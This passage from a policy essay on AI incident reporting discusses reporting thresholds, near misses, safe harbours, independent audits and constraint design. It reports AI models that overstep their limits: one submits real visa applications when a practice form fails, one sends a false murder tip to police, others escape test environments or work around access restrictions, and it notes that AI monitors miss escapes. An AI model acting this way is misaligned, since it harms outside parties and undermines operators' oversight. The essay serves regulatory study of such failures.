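OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health or property. If the same containment failure did little damage, the developer might have no duty to report it.

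In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach, blaming a lack of safeguards (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state sued even though its own law had not required a report of the incident.

### Twenty unintended visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

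Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this type of behaviour and three others, including working around restrictions to access data that required a fee. The company considers these cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents and says the ones it has found had minimal impact.

Another model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered it in late September and notified the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The visa application from May went unnoticed for about four months.

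Legal deadlines usually start when a company discovers or confirms an incident. Under a 15-day rule, a company that discovers a four-month-old incident and reports it two weeks later has complied, while one that discovers an incident the day it happens and reports it 16 days later has not. Such a deadline can discourage companies from searching for incidents, because an undiscovered incident creates no duty to report. Regulators could also ask when the incident happened and how the company found it, to identify companies that detect incidents slowly.

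Many incidents may remain undiscovered. Johnson reports that researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. According to the same article, Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing. Even under a reporting law, companies cannot report escapes that those monitors miss.

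### What a high threshold hides

A high reporting threshold yields very few reports to learn from. Suppose agents escape from their test environments 300 times a year and one escape in 1,000 causes serious injury. A law that covers only serious injuries would produce about one report every three years, while a law that covers all escapes would produce nearly six a week.

If the rate of escapes doubled, the betting-based test for a single harm would raise an alarm in about the time that 7.8 reports normally take to arrive. That is about nine days if companies report every escape, and 26 years if they report only injuries. An alarm after 26 years would be useless, since the systems would have changed completely long before then.

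The federal guidelines avoid this problem by defining incidents by the agent's behaviour. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, even if no outsider is affected. The visa applications would probably qualify, although they did almost no damage. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the guidelines treat the agent's actions as instructed, which keeps attacks on AI systems separate from failures of the systems themselves.

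However, a low threshold might give regulators more weak reports than they can handle. Banks, casinos and other financial businesses in the United States face penalties for failing to report suspicious activity, and they filed about 4.6 million such reports in 2023. If an AI regulator received 100,000 reports a year and each took an hour to read, it would need about 50 full-time staff just to read them. A small developer might also spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on preventing incidents.

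The burden of reporting depends on what each report must contain. Drug companies in the United States must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, but can send most other reports in periodic batches. AI companies could likewise report injuries and break-ins immediately, and submit a monthly table with one line for each minor escape. The regulator could then run its statistical tests on the table and ask for details only where a pattern appeared. It would first need a common scale of severity, which the federal guidelines leave for future work.

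### Proposals for reform

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations, including to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

#### Near misses

The federal guidelines define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a working password for an outside server and stop before using it. Hoefer argues that near-miss reports can show which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures.

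Near misses are useful only if they have the same causes as serious incidents. They are a surrogate outcome and can mislead as the irregular heartbeats did in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. A developer could halve its near misses by fixing a harmless error that caused most of them, without reducing the risk of a disaster. Regulators would therefore have to check which kinds of near miss tend to precede real harm, which again requires records of both.

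#### Protected reporting

A candid report describes what failed and when the company knew, and Hoefer points out that this information would also help anyone who wanted to sue or prosecute the company. Bonta's lawsuit is an example of this risk. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they reported early and honestly. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has begun to move in this direction by urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

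Aviation has used a version of this idea since 1976. Pilots report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The main objection is that a company could escape responsibility by confessing first. This is more serious for AI companies than for pilots, who also risk their own lives. A narrower protection would stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let victims sue using logs and other records. Companies would then have less reason to be candid, because a victim's lawyer might still use the report to find those records.

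#### Independent investigation

Companies mostly investigated the incidents of 2026 themselves or with a few outside groups they chose. GovAI says the investigations identified useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's rules do not require. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

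An auditor may hesitate to criticise the company that pays it. Johnson also reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on small research groups instead of established security firms. But a security firm may know little about why a model misbehaved, and any outsider needs access to trade secrets and perhaps to dangerous capabilities. Independent investigators also need the evidence to survive, so GovAI wants rules on which data developers must preserve.

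It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. Victims could then report break-ins, giving regulators a second list to compare with the companies' reports. If companies reported 40 escapes, victims reported 10, and 4 appeared on both lists, the capture-recapture method would estimate 100 escapes in total. The estimate would be too low if companies found some escapes only because a victim complained.

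#### Exposure data

Anthropic's 20 visa applications might have come from 200 test runs with web access or from two million. If companies reported the number of agent runs each month, regulators could compare rates between companies and over time.

A single count of runs would be too crude, because an agent that can only read web pages is less dangerous than one that can make payments. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that regulators should judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting rather than by the computing power used to train it. Regulators could count runs in the same categories. Companies may object that these figures would reveal their research plans, but they could report the figures in confidence or in broad ranges.

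Matias and Zhang's more basic objection to New York's law is that it covers only large developers. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, and no large developer would be able to observe such an attack. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. This would cover more incidents but also produce more duplicate and weak reports. They also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports easier to submit.

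### From a confirmed harm to a new constraint

Once investigators have confirmed a harm, the developer has to write a rule against it that a system can follow and a detector can check. The choice of rule determines what the system can still do. After the visa applications, a narrow rule might have forbidden models to submit visa forms during tests. That would have barely restricted the models, but it would not have prevented the false murder tip. A rule against submitting any real form would cover both cases, but a monitor would have to recognise every kind of form.

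Anthropic chose a broader rule and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A network filter can enforce this rule without judging the model's intent, which is much more reliable than training the model on 20 examples. However, simulated websites are less realistic, so tests on them may miss problems that appear only on real ones. The rule also doesn't cover agents that customers use on the live web, so the developer still needs to constrain how those agents behave.

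When no filter can block a harm, the developer can use confirmed cases both as training examples and as a permanent test that every later version must pass. The developer should keep some of them out of training, because a model may learn to avoid the exact situations it was trained on and still fail in slightly different ones.

Publicity around the incident makes it harder to tell whether the new constraint works. After the Hugging Face breach, other developers searched their records and quickly found similar incidents that nobody had noticed. The Janssen count rose from 6 to 15 in ten days while the number of doses rose by less than a fifth, partly because doctors now knew what to look for. In both cases, reports increased much more than any harm did.

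Suppose a company's routine monitoring finds 4 escapes in the spring. After a widely reported incident, the company searches its summer logs more thoroughly and finds 40. In the autumn it introduces a new constraint, returns to routine monitoring and finds 20. The constraint appears to have halved the number of escapes, even though routine monitoring found five times as many as in the spring. To compare the seasons fairly, the company can run the thorough search on the logs from all three and divide each count by the number of agent runs that season. If it has deleted the spring logs, it can't tell whether escapes were as rare that season as routine monitoring suggested.
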